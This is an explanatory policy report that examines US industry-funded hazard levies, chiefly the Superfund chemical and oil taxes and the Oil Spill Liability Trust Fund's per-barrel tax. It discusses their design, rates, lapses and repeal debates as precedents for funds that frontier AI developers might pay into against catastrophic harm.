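# Industry-Funded Hazard Levies as Precedents for AI Risk Funds

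## What a hazard levy is, and why it is discussed for AI

A hazard levy is a charge that a risky industry must pay and that the law reserves for dealing with that industry's harms or risks. In the United States, oil companies have paid one on each barrel, nuclear utilities on each kilowatt-hour and coal operators on each ton, and banks pay premiums into a fund that protects depositors when a bank fails. Lawmakers meant the money for cleanup, compensation, waste disposal or oversight, and several of these schemes go back more than forty years. Their record could help predict what would happen if frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, paid into a fund for the harm those models might do. In particular, it bears on whether the money would reach the people harmed and whether having to pay would make the companies take more care.

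Interest in such a fund comes from the size of the losses people fear. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of its model liability bill, assumes that one failure of a frontier model could do more damage than any victim, business user or insurer can absorb. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that AI could help someone cause more damage than either the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, or Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion. A court can order a company to pay for such an event, but the victims will collect only what the company has.

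Several writers have proposed AI versions of these funds, and most name the precedent they copy. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) draws on a Vermont law that bills large greenhouse gas emitters for climate damage. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on nuclear power insurance, and Friedman draws on the guaranty funds that pay claims when insurers fail. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) borrows from the bonds that insurers sell to cover hurricane losses. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that one of the leading AI developers has also suggested a tax on itself, to pay for jobs lost to AI rather than for catastrophes.

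### The choices in any levy

Anyone drafting a hazard levy has to decide what to charge, at what rate, when to collect, who holds the money and what event releases it.

A levy is easiest to charge on something a firm already counts, such as tons, barrels or sales. In 1992, Superfund, the US program for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste sites, drew on a tax of 9.7 cents a barrel on petroleum and taxes of 22 cents to $4.87 a ton on 42 chemicals (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf 1999, *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry*). The contamination came from waste that escaped, which is much harder to measure than chemicals sold. Sweden partly solved this problem for nitrogen oxides from large heat and power plants. It charged plants with meters for their measured emissions and charged the rest based on an assumed emission rate above the typical one, which gave them a reason to buy a meter.

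A flat levy charges the same amount per unit however careful the payer is. A risk-based levy rises or falls with the payer's own measured risk, as a good insurance premium does. Economists use the corrective tax as a benchmark, which equals the expected harm to others from one more unit of the activity. Legislators have seldom used it. Fullerton (1996), in *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*, found that Congress set each US environmental tax at whatever rate would raise a chosen sum for a fund. Superfund rates therefore followed the cost of cleaning up old sites, which is unrelated to the harm from using another ton of chemicals today.

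Accidents can bankrupt the firms that cause them, so it matters whether a levy is collected before or after a loss. Ex ante funding collects money beforehand, so cash can be available the day after an accident, but someone has to guess how much to collect. Ex post funding charges the industry after a loss, which avoids the guess and lets firms keep their capital until then. However, the levy may come due when the whole industry is in trouble, and if the firm that caused the loss has failed, its more careful competitors pay.

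Earmarking reserves the revenue of a charge by law for a stated purpose, but how safe the money is depends a good deal on what later legislatures choose to do with it. In the US federal budget, earmarked money usually goes into a trust fund, an account that records earmarked receipts and spending and whose balance is normally held in Treasury securities. In a private trust, neither the trustee nor the beneficiary can change the terms. But the federal government owns the assets of most of its trust funds and can change the law to alter what it collects, what it pays out or what the money is for, according to the White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026). The securities are a legal claim on the Treasury, but the government is both debtor and creditor, so they cancel out on its overall balance sheet. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government has to raise revenue,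 cut other spending or borrow to redeem them. General taxpayers also contribute to these accounts. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 11 of the 13 dedicated funds it examined had received general revenue on top of their own.

Finally, a fund needs a rule for when to pay. It can wait for a court to find someone liable, or it can pay once a measurement passes a set threshold. AI Frontiers described court awards as accurate but slow, and said measured events allow quick payment only if someone has picked the right measurement in advance. A blackout is a harder trigger to use than oil on a beach, because investigators may argue for months over what part an AI model played.

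### Four jobs for one charge

A levy can fund cleanup, victim compensation, and prevention or oversight, and it can deter firms from taking risks. Cleanup, compensation, prevention and oversight depend on how the government spends the money. Deterrence, if it works at all, works when a firm calculates what it will owe, regardless of how the money is spent.

Fullerton separated two meanings of the slogan "the polluter pays." As a principle of efficiency, it means charging for each unit of pollution, so that polluters save money by polluting less. As a principle of fairness, it means collecting the right total from the parties responsible. The Superfund tax on chemicals may have met the fairness test, since it probably collected from the industries whose waste filled the sites, but it gave firms no reason to handle their waste more safely.

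Even the fairness argument for a levy is weaker than it looks, because firms pass the charge on to their customers. Fullerton traced US environmental taxes through a model of what industries buy from one another. The taxes fell on nine inputs, at rates of up to 7 percent, and raised prices in all 41 industries in the model, mostly by less than 1 percent and never by more than 2 percent. The burden was spread much like that of a broad tax, which would have been cheaper to collect.

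### Care and activity level

Economists who study accidents distinguish care, meaning how safely a firm does something, from activity level, meaning how much of it the firm does. The standard model of care is short. A firm spends x a year on safety. The yearly chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys less than the one before. If the accident happens, the firm must bear a loss L. It chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

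x + p(x)L

The firm keeps spending on safety until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, that is, until −p′(x)L = 1. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) shows that a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will choose the level of care that is best for society, because the firm and society are then minimizing the same sum of safety spending and expected loss.

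Now add a flat levy of t on each of the q units the firm sells. Its total becomes x + p(x)L + tq. The new term contains no x, so another dollar of safety saves exactly what it saved before and the firm leaves its safety budget alone. The term does contain q. Each unit now costs t more to sell, prices go up, customers buy less, and there is somewhat less of the dangerous activity. A risk-based levy is different because the charge itself shrinks as x grows, which gives the firm a further reason to spend. (A flat levy can still raise care by an indirect route, if the money pays for inspectors who insist on it.)

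Fullerton and colleagues estimated how much a government gives up by taxing output instead of pollution. In their model, with parameters they considered plausible, a new output tax produced less than half the welfare gain of a new emissions tax. The gap was wider where firms could more easily switch to cleaner methods, which an output tax does not reward. Even so, they concluded that a government that can only tax output should raise prices by as much as the ideal emissions tax would have, so if that tax would have raised prices by 12 percent, the output tax should too.

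A numerical example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a firm's operations carry a 1 percent chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to other people, and that $2 million a year of extra safety spending would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The expected damage falls from $10 million a year to $5 million. Society gains $5 million for $2 million and should want the firm to spend it. Whether the firm does so depends on what it stands to pay:

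| The firm's position | Expected yearly cost without the spending | Expected yearly cost with it | Does it spend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a flat $10 million levy and owes nothing more after an accident | $10 million | $12 million | No |
| Pays a levy that falls from $10 million to $5 million if it takes the precaution | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Pays no levy, is liable for the damage, has $200 million in assets | $2 million | $3 million | No |

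The flat levy fails here partly because the fund bears the whole loss. If the same firm stayed fully liable and had a billion dollars to lose, it would spend the $2 million whether or not it also paid a levy. Relieving a firm of its liability in exchange for a fixed payment creates what economists call moral hazard, where the firm takes less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

The risk-based levy does not have to be precise. The precaution reduces expected damage by $5 million, and any discount above $2 million would persuade this firm to take it. But whoever sets the levy must be able to tell whether the firm took the precaution.

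### Firms that cannot pay

The firm with $200 million in assets is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. Halving the chance of an accident saves it only $1 million a year, because $200 million is the most it can lose. The safety spending would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $400 million to lose.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave an early formal account of this. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and so takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it can lose at most $100 million, and might then spend too little on running the plant safely. Such parties also have little reason to buy insurance. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths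 of the premium on full coverage would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Some AI proposals would have governments make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to make customers more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are. When insurers cannot, it makes customers less careful, since they no longer have even their own assets at risk.

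*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly what insurers might feasibly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many of the start-ups plausibly could not. The finances it used date from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic is worth many times that now, so probably fewer developers would be unable to pay. But whether a firm is judgment-proof depends as much on the size of the loss as on the firm's finances. The largest technology companies might survive a bill the size of Hurricane Katrina's, but none could pay for a pandemic.

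Trout also came to doubt the 2024 paper's position that limited assets are the main problem. The basic model assumes that a firm cares only about the money it has today, so it leaves out the future profits a bankrupt firm would lose and any other goals its leaders may have. Trout asked readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and guessed that their chief executives would behave much as they do now, because they believe they are in a race with enormous stakes. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, even a well-designed levy would change firms' behavior less than the arithmetic above implies.

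Charging for risk in advance has one clear advantage over suing afterward. Shavell's survey gives the case of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm. The firm could not pay $1 million in damages, but it could pay a corrective tax of $10,000, the expected harm, and would then face the full cost of the risk when deciding whether to take it. To set that tax, however, the government has to know the probability of harm, whereas courts can wait and measure the harm after it occurs. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argued that a practical tax will typically miss some of the things that make one firm more dangerous than another. A regulator of banks or oil tankers can at least consult decades of losses, but there is no loss record from which to work out a rate for an AI catastrophe.

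## The Superfund taxes on chemicals and oil

Congress had almost no record of past losses to work from when it created Superfund in 1980. No agency kept a central list of toxic waste dumps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had identified 5,790 suspect sites and inspected about a thousand of them, while the lowest estimate of the national total was 50,000. These figures come from a Senate committee's report on the bill, reprinted in Needham and Menefee's *Superfund* (1983).

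The best known of the sites was Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. In the 1940s the Hooker Chemical Company began dumping drums of waste in an abandoned canal there, and in 1953 the city bought the filled-in land for a dollar to build a school. By 1978 toxic chemicals had seeped into the basements of nearby houses, and the state began moving families out. The committee expected the cleanup to cost $125 million. The government could sue Hooker because the company still existed, but many other dumps had been left by companies that had since closed or by illegal dumpers whom nobody could trace. The main federal fund for chemical spills, worth $35 million, was nearly empty.

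### Liability first, then the fund

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) relies first on polluters. EPA looks for the companies that produced the waste, the haulers that moved it, and the owners and operators of the site, and asks them to clean up the site at their own expense. If they refuse, EPA can do the work with money from the fund and sue them for the cost. The fund absorbs the cost when EPA cannot find anyone responsible or finds only companies that cannot pay.

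Liability under CERCLA is strict, so a company has to pay even if it was not careless. It is retroactive, so the company also has to pay for waste it dumped before 1980, even if that was legal at the time. It is also joint and several, so EPA can collect the whole cost of a site from any one of the companies responsible and leave that company to recover what it can from the others. If ten companies used a dump and nine have gone bankrupt, the tenth may have to pay for all of it, unless it can show a court how to divide the harm.

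The law's designers expected liability, rather than the tax, to make companies careful. At a hearing in 1979, Senator Edmund Muskie asked what deterrent there was in a fee. Thomas Jorling, an EPA official, answered that the fee "is not designed to be a deterrent" but to raise money, and that the liability provisions were the deterrent. This fits the standard model of care, in which a flat charge does not change how much a company spends on safety.

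One of the committee's examples shows how much liability could matter. Manufacturers in Hopewell, Virginia, had let the pesticide kepone escape into the James River for years. According to the head of the EPA, they could have controlled the discharges for $200,000. Known claims came to more than $20 million, so a company would have had reason to spend the $200,000 if it saw more than a 1 percent chance of paying those claims. Cleaning the river would have cost about $8 billion, so the EPA head thought nobody would ever do it.

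### Why Congress taxed ingredients instead of waste

Congress still needed money for the sites that no polluter would pay for. The Senate bill at first charged companies that generated hazardous substances. Even after leaving out several hundred thousand very small firms, the government would have had to collect from at least 260,000 companies. The committee decided that the fee was impossible to administer and feared that it would lead firms to act against the bill's environmental purposes, presumably by dumping waste in secret.

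The committee moved the charge to the start of the supply chain. Nearly all hazardous waste derives from a few basic chemicals, known as feedstocks, and fewer than 1,000 taxpayers would have to pay a tax on those. The committee's bill listed 46 inputs. The final law taxed crude oil, imported petroleum products and 42 chemicals, which Congress chose because manufacturers make so many other chemicals from them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). The committee expected the taxpayers to pass the cost on and saw this as an advantage, because everyone who used hazardous products would then share it.

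In *Financing Superfund*, Carlson and Bausell (1987) compared the feedstock tax with several taxes on waste. A waste tax could reward a firm for producing less waste or for burning it instead of burying it, especially if the rate varied with the danger. But the government would have needed to know what waste each firm produced and where it went, and in 1987 nobody had a reliable count of the firms. A waste tax would also raise less money as firms responded to it. The studies they reviewed suggested that annual revenue could fall by as much as half within five years. The feedstock tax brought in about $250 million a year from some 600 companies, and ten large chemical and oil companies paid almost half of it.

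CERCLA also put a small tax on waste itself, $2.13 per dry ton delivered to a licensed disposal facility. The money went to a separate fund to cover such facilities after they closed. Belal reported in *Environmental Taxes* that this new tax had raised $1.7 million by the end of 1983. The taxes on oil and chemicals had raised $676 million since April 1981.

### How far the rates followed the danger

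The committee divided the revenue it wanted according to where hazardous waste came from: about 65 percent from petrochemicals, 20 percent from inorganic chemicals and 15 percent from oil. The rate for each group then followed from its expected sales:

tax per ton = revenue wanted from the group ÷ tons the group would sell

The tax on most petrochemicals was $4.87 a ton. For inorganic chemicals, according to Fullerton, the tax was 17 cents a ton plus $4.28 times the share of the chemical's weight that came from hazardous elements, capped at 2 percent of its 1980 wholesale price. Pure arsenic counted entirely as hazardous, so its rate was $0.17 + $4.28 = $4.45. Arsenic trioxide is about 76 percent arsenic by weight, so its rate was $3.41. Chlorine's rate would also have been $4.45, but it was $2.70, probably because of the price cap. That would imply a wholesale price of $135 a ton.

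*Superfund Excise Tax Exhibits* (2022), compiled by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists most of the old rates below. Congress doubled all of them when it brought the tax back in 2022.

| Chemical | Old rate per ton | Rate per ton since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Butane | $4.87 | $9.74 |
| Benzene | $4.87 | $9.74 |
| Arsenic | $4.45 | $8.90 |
| Cadmium | $4.45 | $8.90 |
| Chlorine | $2.70 | $5.40 |
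| Potassium hydroxide | $0.22 | $0.44 |

These rates follow toxicity only loosely. Butane, the fuel in cigarette lighters, carries a higher tax than arsenic or cadmium, and the same tax as benzene, which causes cancer. The formula for inorganic chemicals accounted for how much of a chemical was hazardous but not how hazardous it was, and the price limit lowered the tax on cheap chemicals regardless of their danger.

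The rates were also a poor guide to cleanup costs. Carlson and Bausell noted that the wastes attributed to each feedstock did not clearly match the wastes at Superfund sites. Fullerton explained that this was partly because the contamination came mostly from by-products, whose toxicity depends on how manufacturers use the ingredients. The Senate committee had foreseen some of this, and its bill would have let officials adjust the rates after three years to reflect what the fund was paying for. Congress instead doubled every rate, which kept the proportions between chemicals the same as in 1995.

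### A larger fund and a broader tax

The first fund, meant to raise $1.6 billion, was far too small. By 1985, estimates of what the federal government would eventually spend ranged from $22.7 billion (EPA) to more than $100 billion (Congress's Office of Technology Assessment). In 1986 Congress enlarged the program and sought additional taxpayers to fund it. The oil tax rose from its initial 0.79 cents a barrel to 9.7 cents by the early 1990s.

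Congress also taxed imported chemicals made from the 42 feedstocks, so that foreign producers would not have an advantage. This was fair to American manufacturers, but the tax took a lot of work to administer for the revenue it raised. By 1992 the list had grown to 127 substances, each with a rate meant to match the tax on its ingredients, and together they brought in $16.5 million, about 1 percent of Superfund's tax revenue.

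The third addition was a tax of 0.12 percent on corporate income above $2 million a year, which companies owed whether or not they handled anything hazardous. It used the definition of income from the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation meant to stop profitable companies from using deductions to avoid tax. In 1990, 70 percent of the companies that paid the Superfund tax did not owe the minimum tax. Fullerton put the cost of the extra paperwork at $518 million a year, about as much as the tax raised. The estimate is rough because it rests on a survey of very large companies, but it shows how a small earmarked tax can cost payers far more than it raises.

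### The lapse and the return

These taxes expired at the end of 1995. Members introduced bills to renew them in every Congress that followed, but none of the taxes returned until 2022. EPA had spent the remaining tax money by the end of September 2003, and after that most of the fund's money came from general revenue, with smaller amounts from fines, interest and lawsuits against polluters. In the years before the taxes returned, Congress appropriated roughly $1.2 billion annually from the fund.

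CERCLA's liability rules stayed in force throughout the gap, so companies that EPA could connect to a site still had to pay for its cleanup. But the industry's shared contribution to the other sites ended, and general taxpayers covered most of that cost for more than a quarter of a century.

The infrastructure law of November 2021 revived the chemical taxes from July 2022 through December 31, 2031. It also extended the import tax to more products. The Treasury can now add an imported substance if taxed chemicals make up 20 percent of its weight or value, down from 50 percent. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 revived the oil tax from January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, adjusted yearly for inflation, with no end date. The rate for 2026 is 18 cents, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), which also announced that a separate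 oil spill tax collected under the same section had lapsed. Congress did not revive the corporate tax, which it had formally repealed in 2014.

The chemical rates are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices more than tripled between 1980 and 2022, so even the doubled rates are lower in real terms than the ones Congress first set.

### Who pays for cleanup

Responsible parties have paid for about 70 percent of cleanup work at Superfund sites, according to the figure usually quoted. Polluters therefore pay mostly through liability, and the taxes help cover the rest of the work. States also contribute, paying 10 percent of the cost when EPA funds a long-term cleanup and at least half if the state or a local government operated the site. Federal agencies use separate appropriations to clean up their own sites, 175 of which are on the National Priorities List.

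General taxpayers have continued to help fund the program since the taxes returned. In the 2024 fiscal year, EPA released $696 million from the revived taxes, including $560 million for construction at cleanup sites. But the 2021 law had also given the program $3.5 billion from general revenue, and EPA had committed or spent almost $3.3 billion of it by October 2024. EPA used that money to clear a backlog of 49 sites waiting for funds. The revived taxes have also raised less than forecast, and Congress has cut the program's regular appropriation.

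### The case for repeal and the reply

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, argued in 2026 that its members had already paid for Superfund several times over by cleaning up sites they contaminated, covering the shares of bankrupt companies at sites they had used together, and paying corporate taxes. It also said that members' facilities make up a very small percentage of current sites, yet every chemical manufacturer owes the tax. The Heritage Foundation's *Superfund Legislation* similarly objected before CERCLA passed that Congress would charge companies for being associated with waste, whether or not they had caused any harm.

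The Council also expects the chemical taxes to cost $3 billion from 2027 through 2031, or about $600 million a year. It says most of this falls on ethylene, propylene, benzene, chlorine and xylene, and that the tax could exceed the profit margin on some products. The Council gave a much larger number in *Sen. Cruz Files Bill to Repeal Costly Chemical Tax on American Manufacturers*, from Sen. Ted Cruz's office, warning of a nearly $15 billion "hit to the U.S. economy" and citing Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The committee's figure, given as $14.5 billion in the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021), was a forecast of how much the tax would raise over ten years. Companies and their customers lose that money, but the government spends it on cleanup, so the economy as a whole loses far less than the full amount.

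The argument about foreign rivals is stronger, though the import tax partly addresses it. The American Chemistry Council's *Analysis of Reinstating Superfund Taxes on Chemicals* predicted that imports would rise and exports fall, including for finished goods such as cars. A car assembled abroad contains plastics made from chemicals that would have been taxable in the United States, and the import tax does not cover most goods that far down the supply chain. The effect is probably small for most products. Congress capped the original rates on inorganic chemicals at 2 percent of 1980 prices, so the doubled rates are at most about 4 percent of those prices, and the chemicals are a small part of a car's cost.

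In the same press release, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that EPA had failed to speed up cleanups despite the new revenue. EPA did clear its backlog in 2022, but it used general revenue, so the clearance is weak evidence for or against the tax.

Supporters of the taxes answer with the slogan "polluter pays." When a site has no solvent owner, they would rather the industries that sold the chemicals pay for it than taxpayers in general. The Senate committee said in 1980 that if general revenue pays for old industrial mistakes, companies may conclude that the longer a problem takes to appear, the less responsible they are for it. This reasoning applies to any long-tail hazard, one whose costs fall due years or decades after the activity that caused them. The Congressional Research Service reports another argument, that the tax collects from companies while they can still pay, in case they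 are bankrupt by the time someone finds their waste.

The industry is right that the tax ignores fault, and a company that pays both the tax and its liabilities may pay more than the cost of the damage it did. As Fullerton pointed out, today's managers and shareholders mostly had nothing to do with the old dumps. But under CERCLA, EPA already bills the companies at fault when it can find them. Repealing the tax would shift the remaining cleanup costs to people who, on the whole, have even less connection to the waste. That seems a reasonable defense of the tax as a way to share the cost of cleaning up old waste, though it does not justify the particular rates.

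Republicans have introduced bills to repeal both taxes. Representative Beth Van Duyne introduced the *Chemical Tax Repeal Act* (2025) in January 2025, and it went to the House Ways and Means Committee. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a companion bill the next month, which went to the Senate Finance Committee. In April 2026, the American Chemistry Council was still urging Congress to pass them.

Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey introduced a separate bill to repeal the oil tax, the Pay Less at the Pump Act, in February 2026, as Borst reported in *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax* (2026). It went to committee on February 12, the day they introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* (2026). A tax of 18 cents a barrel comes to less than half a cent a gallon, since a barrel holds 42 gallons. Any of these bills not passed by early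 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

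## The oil spill fund and its tax on each barrel

Until the end of 2025, oil companies paid a tax on each barrel into the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, on top of the Superfund tax. The fund pays for federal responses to oil spills and compensates people who lose money because of them. Superfund mostly cleans up old waste, but the oil spill fund has to provide money within hours of an accident, so it is a closer model for a sudden AI disaster.

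In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. Congress had created the fund three years earlier but had not yet started collecting the tax meant to fill it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The tax began in January 1990. Later that year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which moved money from several older funds into the new one, set new liability rules and required double hulls on new tankers.

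### Pay first, collect later

When oil spills into US waters, a federal official takes charge of the response, a Coast Guard officer on the coast and usually someone from EPA inland. The official can start spending from the fund without waiting for the spiller to accept blame or for Congress to vote, because the Act provides a standing appropriation. The Congressional Research Service puts the maximum at $150 million a year.

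After an explosion in August 2025 at Smitty's Supply, a lubricant maker in Louisiana, the White House budget office approved a $75 million advance from the fund to continue the cleanup. The approval is listed in *Oil Spill Recovery*, part of OpenOMB's public collection of the office's spending approvals. The office later approved another $45 million for cleanups around the country. With the usual $50 million, OpenOMB lists $170 million in emergency money for the 2026 fiscal year, more than the maximum given by the Congressional Research Service. Automatic budget cuts temporarily withheld 5.7 percent of that money and of the year's expected claims payments, about $12.6 million in all.

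Like CERCLA, the Act imposes strict liability, which falls on the owner or operator of the ship, pipeline or platform. The only defenses are an act of God, an act of war and, in some cases, the conduct of a third party. The company can clean up the spill at its own expense, under the federal official's direction. Otherwise the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center, which runs the fund, bills the company for what the government spends.

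A fisherman who cannot fish, or a hotel owner whose beach is covered in oil, must normally claim from the spiller first. If the spiller denies the claim or has not settled it within 90 days, the claimant can take it to the fund instead of suing. The government pays valid claims, takes over the claimant's right to the money and pursues the spiller, in court if necessary. The money it recovers goes back into the fund.

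If spillers repay what the fund spends, the fund is mostly a lender. It permanently loses money when the government cannot find the spiller, the spiller cannot pay, or the law limits what the spiller owes.

### Limits on liability

For an offshore platform, the Act limits liability for damages, such as lost income and harm to wildlife, but not for removing the oil. The original limit was $75 million. Congress told the government to raise it with inflation at least every three years to keep the financial risk of spills from gradually shifting from the companies to the fund (Federal Register, 2014). The government did not do so for offshore platforms until 2014, when consumer prices were about 80 percent higher than in 1990. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases federal waters for drilling, raised the limit to $167.8 million in 2023. According to BOEM (2023), that was as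 high as it could go without a new law.

The liability limit for a tanker covers cleanup and damages together and rises with the size of the ship. Under the figures the Coast Guard adopted in 2023, the owner of a double-hulled tanker of more than 3,000 gross tons owes at most $2,500 per gross ton or about $21.5 million, whichever is greater. Gross tons measure a ship's internal volume. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit is $250 million.

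A spiller loses this protection if it or its contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It also loses it by failing to report the spill or refusing to cooperate with the cleanup. A spiller that keeps its protection and has paid more than its limit can ask the fund to refund the difference.

The fund also has a spending limit of $1.5 billion per incident, including up to $750 million for damage to natural resources. The cap is meant to stop a single spill from emptying the fund. Congress raised these limits from $1 billion and $500 million in the defense authorization act for the 2023 fiscal year.

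The table shows how the limits combine for the 100,000-ton tanker. It assumes that the owner has no insurance and that the fund stays within its separate limit for natural resources.

| Total cost of the spill | The owner | Owner pays | Fund pays | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Keeps its liability limit | $250 million | $350 million | Nothing |
| $600 million | Broke a safety rule and has $400 million | $400 million | $200 million | Nothing |
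| $3 billion | Keeps its liability limit | $250 million | $1.5 billion | $1.25 billion |

The conditional limit gives owners a reason to follow the rules but weakens their reason to do more. Suppose the tanker has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $600 million spill, and its owner could pay the full amount. The owner expects to pay $2.5 million a year if it follows the rules and $6 million if it breaks them, so obeying them saves $3.5 million a year, even before counting any spills that obeying them prevents. For precautions beyond the rules, though, the owner has only $250 million at stake instead of $600 million, and will tend to spend too little on them. Much therefore depends on how good the government's rules are.

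Because the tax was the same on every barrel, it did not correct this, and the company that paid it was often not the one moving the oil.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. More than 100 million gallons of oil escaped, at least nine times as much as from the Exxon Valdez. The fund's yearly emergency money was too small for the response, so in June Congress let the Coast Guard draw repeated advances of up to $100 million each from the fund. The spill increased the fund's appropriations that year, and the government billed BP and its partners for the cost of the federal response.

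A $75 million limit on liability for damages could have protected BP, but the company agreed to pay legitimate claims above that amount. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, which would have removed the limit anyway. BP and the other responsible companies eventually paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars. The Congressional Research Service notes that these payments did not count toward the fund's cap, then $1 billion, because the companies made them directly, and that a similar spill by different companies could have turned out differently.

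If the well had belonged to a company worth $5 billion, the company and the fund together could have paid at most $6.5 billion under the present cap, less than a tenth of the $67 billion that BP and the others paid. Some of the $67 billion was penalties, which compensate nobody, but even if cleanup and compensation made up only half of it, $6.5 billion would have covered about a fifth of that half. Victims and taxpayers would have borne the rest unless Congress stepped in.

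Deepwater Horizon is good evidence that the fund can pay for an early response and recover the cost from a rich company, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a catastrophe, because BP paid for this one itself.

### A tax that keeps lapsing

Congress has always given the tax an end date, and has several times let that date pass:

| Period | Tax per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 5 cents |
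| 1995 to early 2006 | None |
| 2006 to 2008 | 5 cents |
| 2009 to 2016 | 8 cents |
| 2017 | 9 cents |
| January and February 2018 | None |
| March to December 2018 | 9 cents |
| 2019 | None |
| 2020 to 2025 | 9 cents |
| Since January 2026 | None |

The first lapse lasted more than eleven years, and the fund's balance fell to a low of $485 million in the 2006 fiscal year. The 2019 lapse saved refiners and importers more than $1.5 million a day, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* (2019). That is more than half a billion dollars over the year. Congress was unlikely to collect that money later. Tax specialists told Argus Media that refiners and importers usually pass the tax on to their customers, so a retroactive tax would charge the companies for oil they had already sold at a price that did not include it.

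The IRS seems not to have expected the latest lapse. It had already published a combined rate of 27 cents a barrel for 2026, including 9 cents for oil spills, and had to correct it in January. The oil spill tax was still lapsed in June 2026, when The Tax Adviser's *Fuel tax expirations and new refund provisions require IRS guidance* noted that Congress might revive it, as it had before. Congress does not appear to have done so since.

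Renewing the tax is politically awkward. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025* (2026) lists it among measures that Congress might extend, next to tax breaks for racetracks, film productions and employers who hire disadvantaged workers. It names pending bills to extend each of those breaks but none to extend the oil spill tax. Companies that pay a levy save money while it is expired, so they have less reason to lobby for renewal than people who benefit from a tax break.

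The rate has also not kept up with inflation. Consumer prices in 2025 were roughly two and a half times their 1990 level, so the 9-cent tax was worth less than the original 5 cents had been in 1990.

### Who is covered without paying

When the tax is in force, US refinery operators pay it on the crude oil they receive, and importers pay it on products such as gasoline, according to *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025) by NEFI, a fuel trade group. Companies that export domestic crude, or use it without refining it, also owe the tax.

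Cargo ships can spill large amounts of the fuel they burn. The fund covers those spills, but the ships' owners do not pay the tax. Environmental groups have asked Congress to charge them. Some owners may contribute indirectly when they buy fuel made at a US refinery from taxed crude.

Crude from oil sands, deposits of sand mixed with a very heavy form of oil, is also exempt. In 2011 the IRS decided that it did not meet the tax code's definition of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act has a much wider definition, covering "oil of any kind or in any form," so the fund can pay to clean up oil that was never taxed. The exemption reduces the fund's revenue every year, but a cleanup costs the fund money only if the government cannot recover the expense from the spiller. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least three bills to tax oil sands crude.

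### Whether the fund still needs the tax

The fund's balance rose from its 2006 low to $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, mostly because of the tax. That would pay for six incidents at the $1.5 billion cap. The fund earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than Congress had recently been appropriating from it. It is also due to receive $76 million a year through 2031 from a Deepwater Horizon penalty settlement. The balance should therefore keep growing without the tax unless a large spill occurs.

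The main reply is that a huge spill could still threaten the fund. Flow Water Advocates, a Great Lakes group, argues in *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* that the tax may be essential if Line 5, an oil pipeline that crosses the lakes, fails badly. In the previous Congress, members introduced bills to make the tax permanent and raise it to 10 cents a barrel.

But the cap weakens this argument. The fund can spend no more than $1.5 billion on one spill, however much it holds. That is about 16 percent of its 2024 balance, so the fund would run out only if several spills reached the cap close together and little money was recovered from the companies responsible. Someone worried about another Deepwater Horizon should want Congress to raise the cap first. Even with a higher cap, the tax brings in only about $500 million a year, so it would take more than a century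 to raise the difference between the fund's balance and the $67 billion that BP and the others paid.

A better case for the tax is that the money could prevent spills. An opinion piece in Common Dreams in December 2025 proposed keeping perhaps $5 billion for emergencies and spending the rest on measures such as tug escorts for tankers in dangerous passages, more inspections, and plugging abandoned wells. It said crews typically recover only 2 to 6 percent of the oil from a major marine spill, so money spent afterward can do little for the environment.

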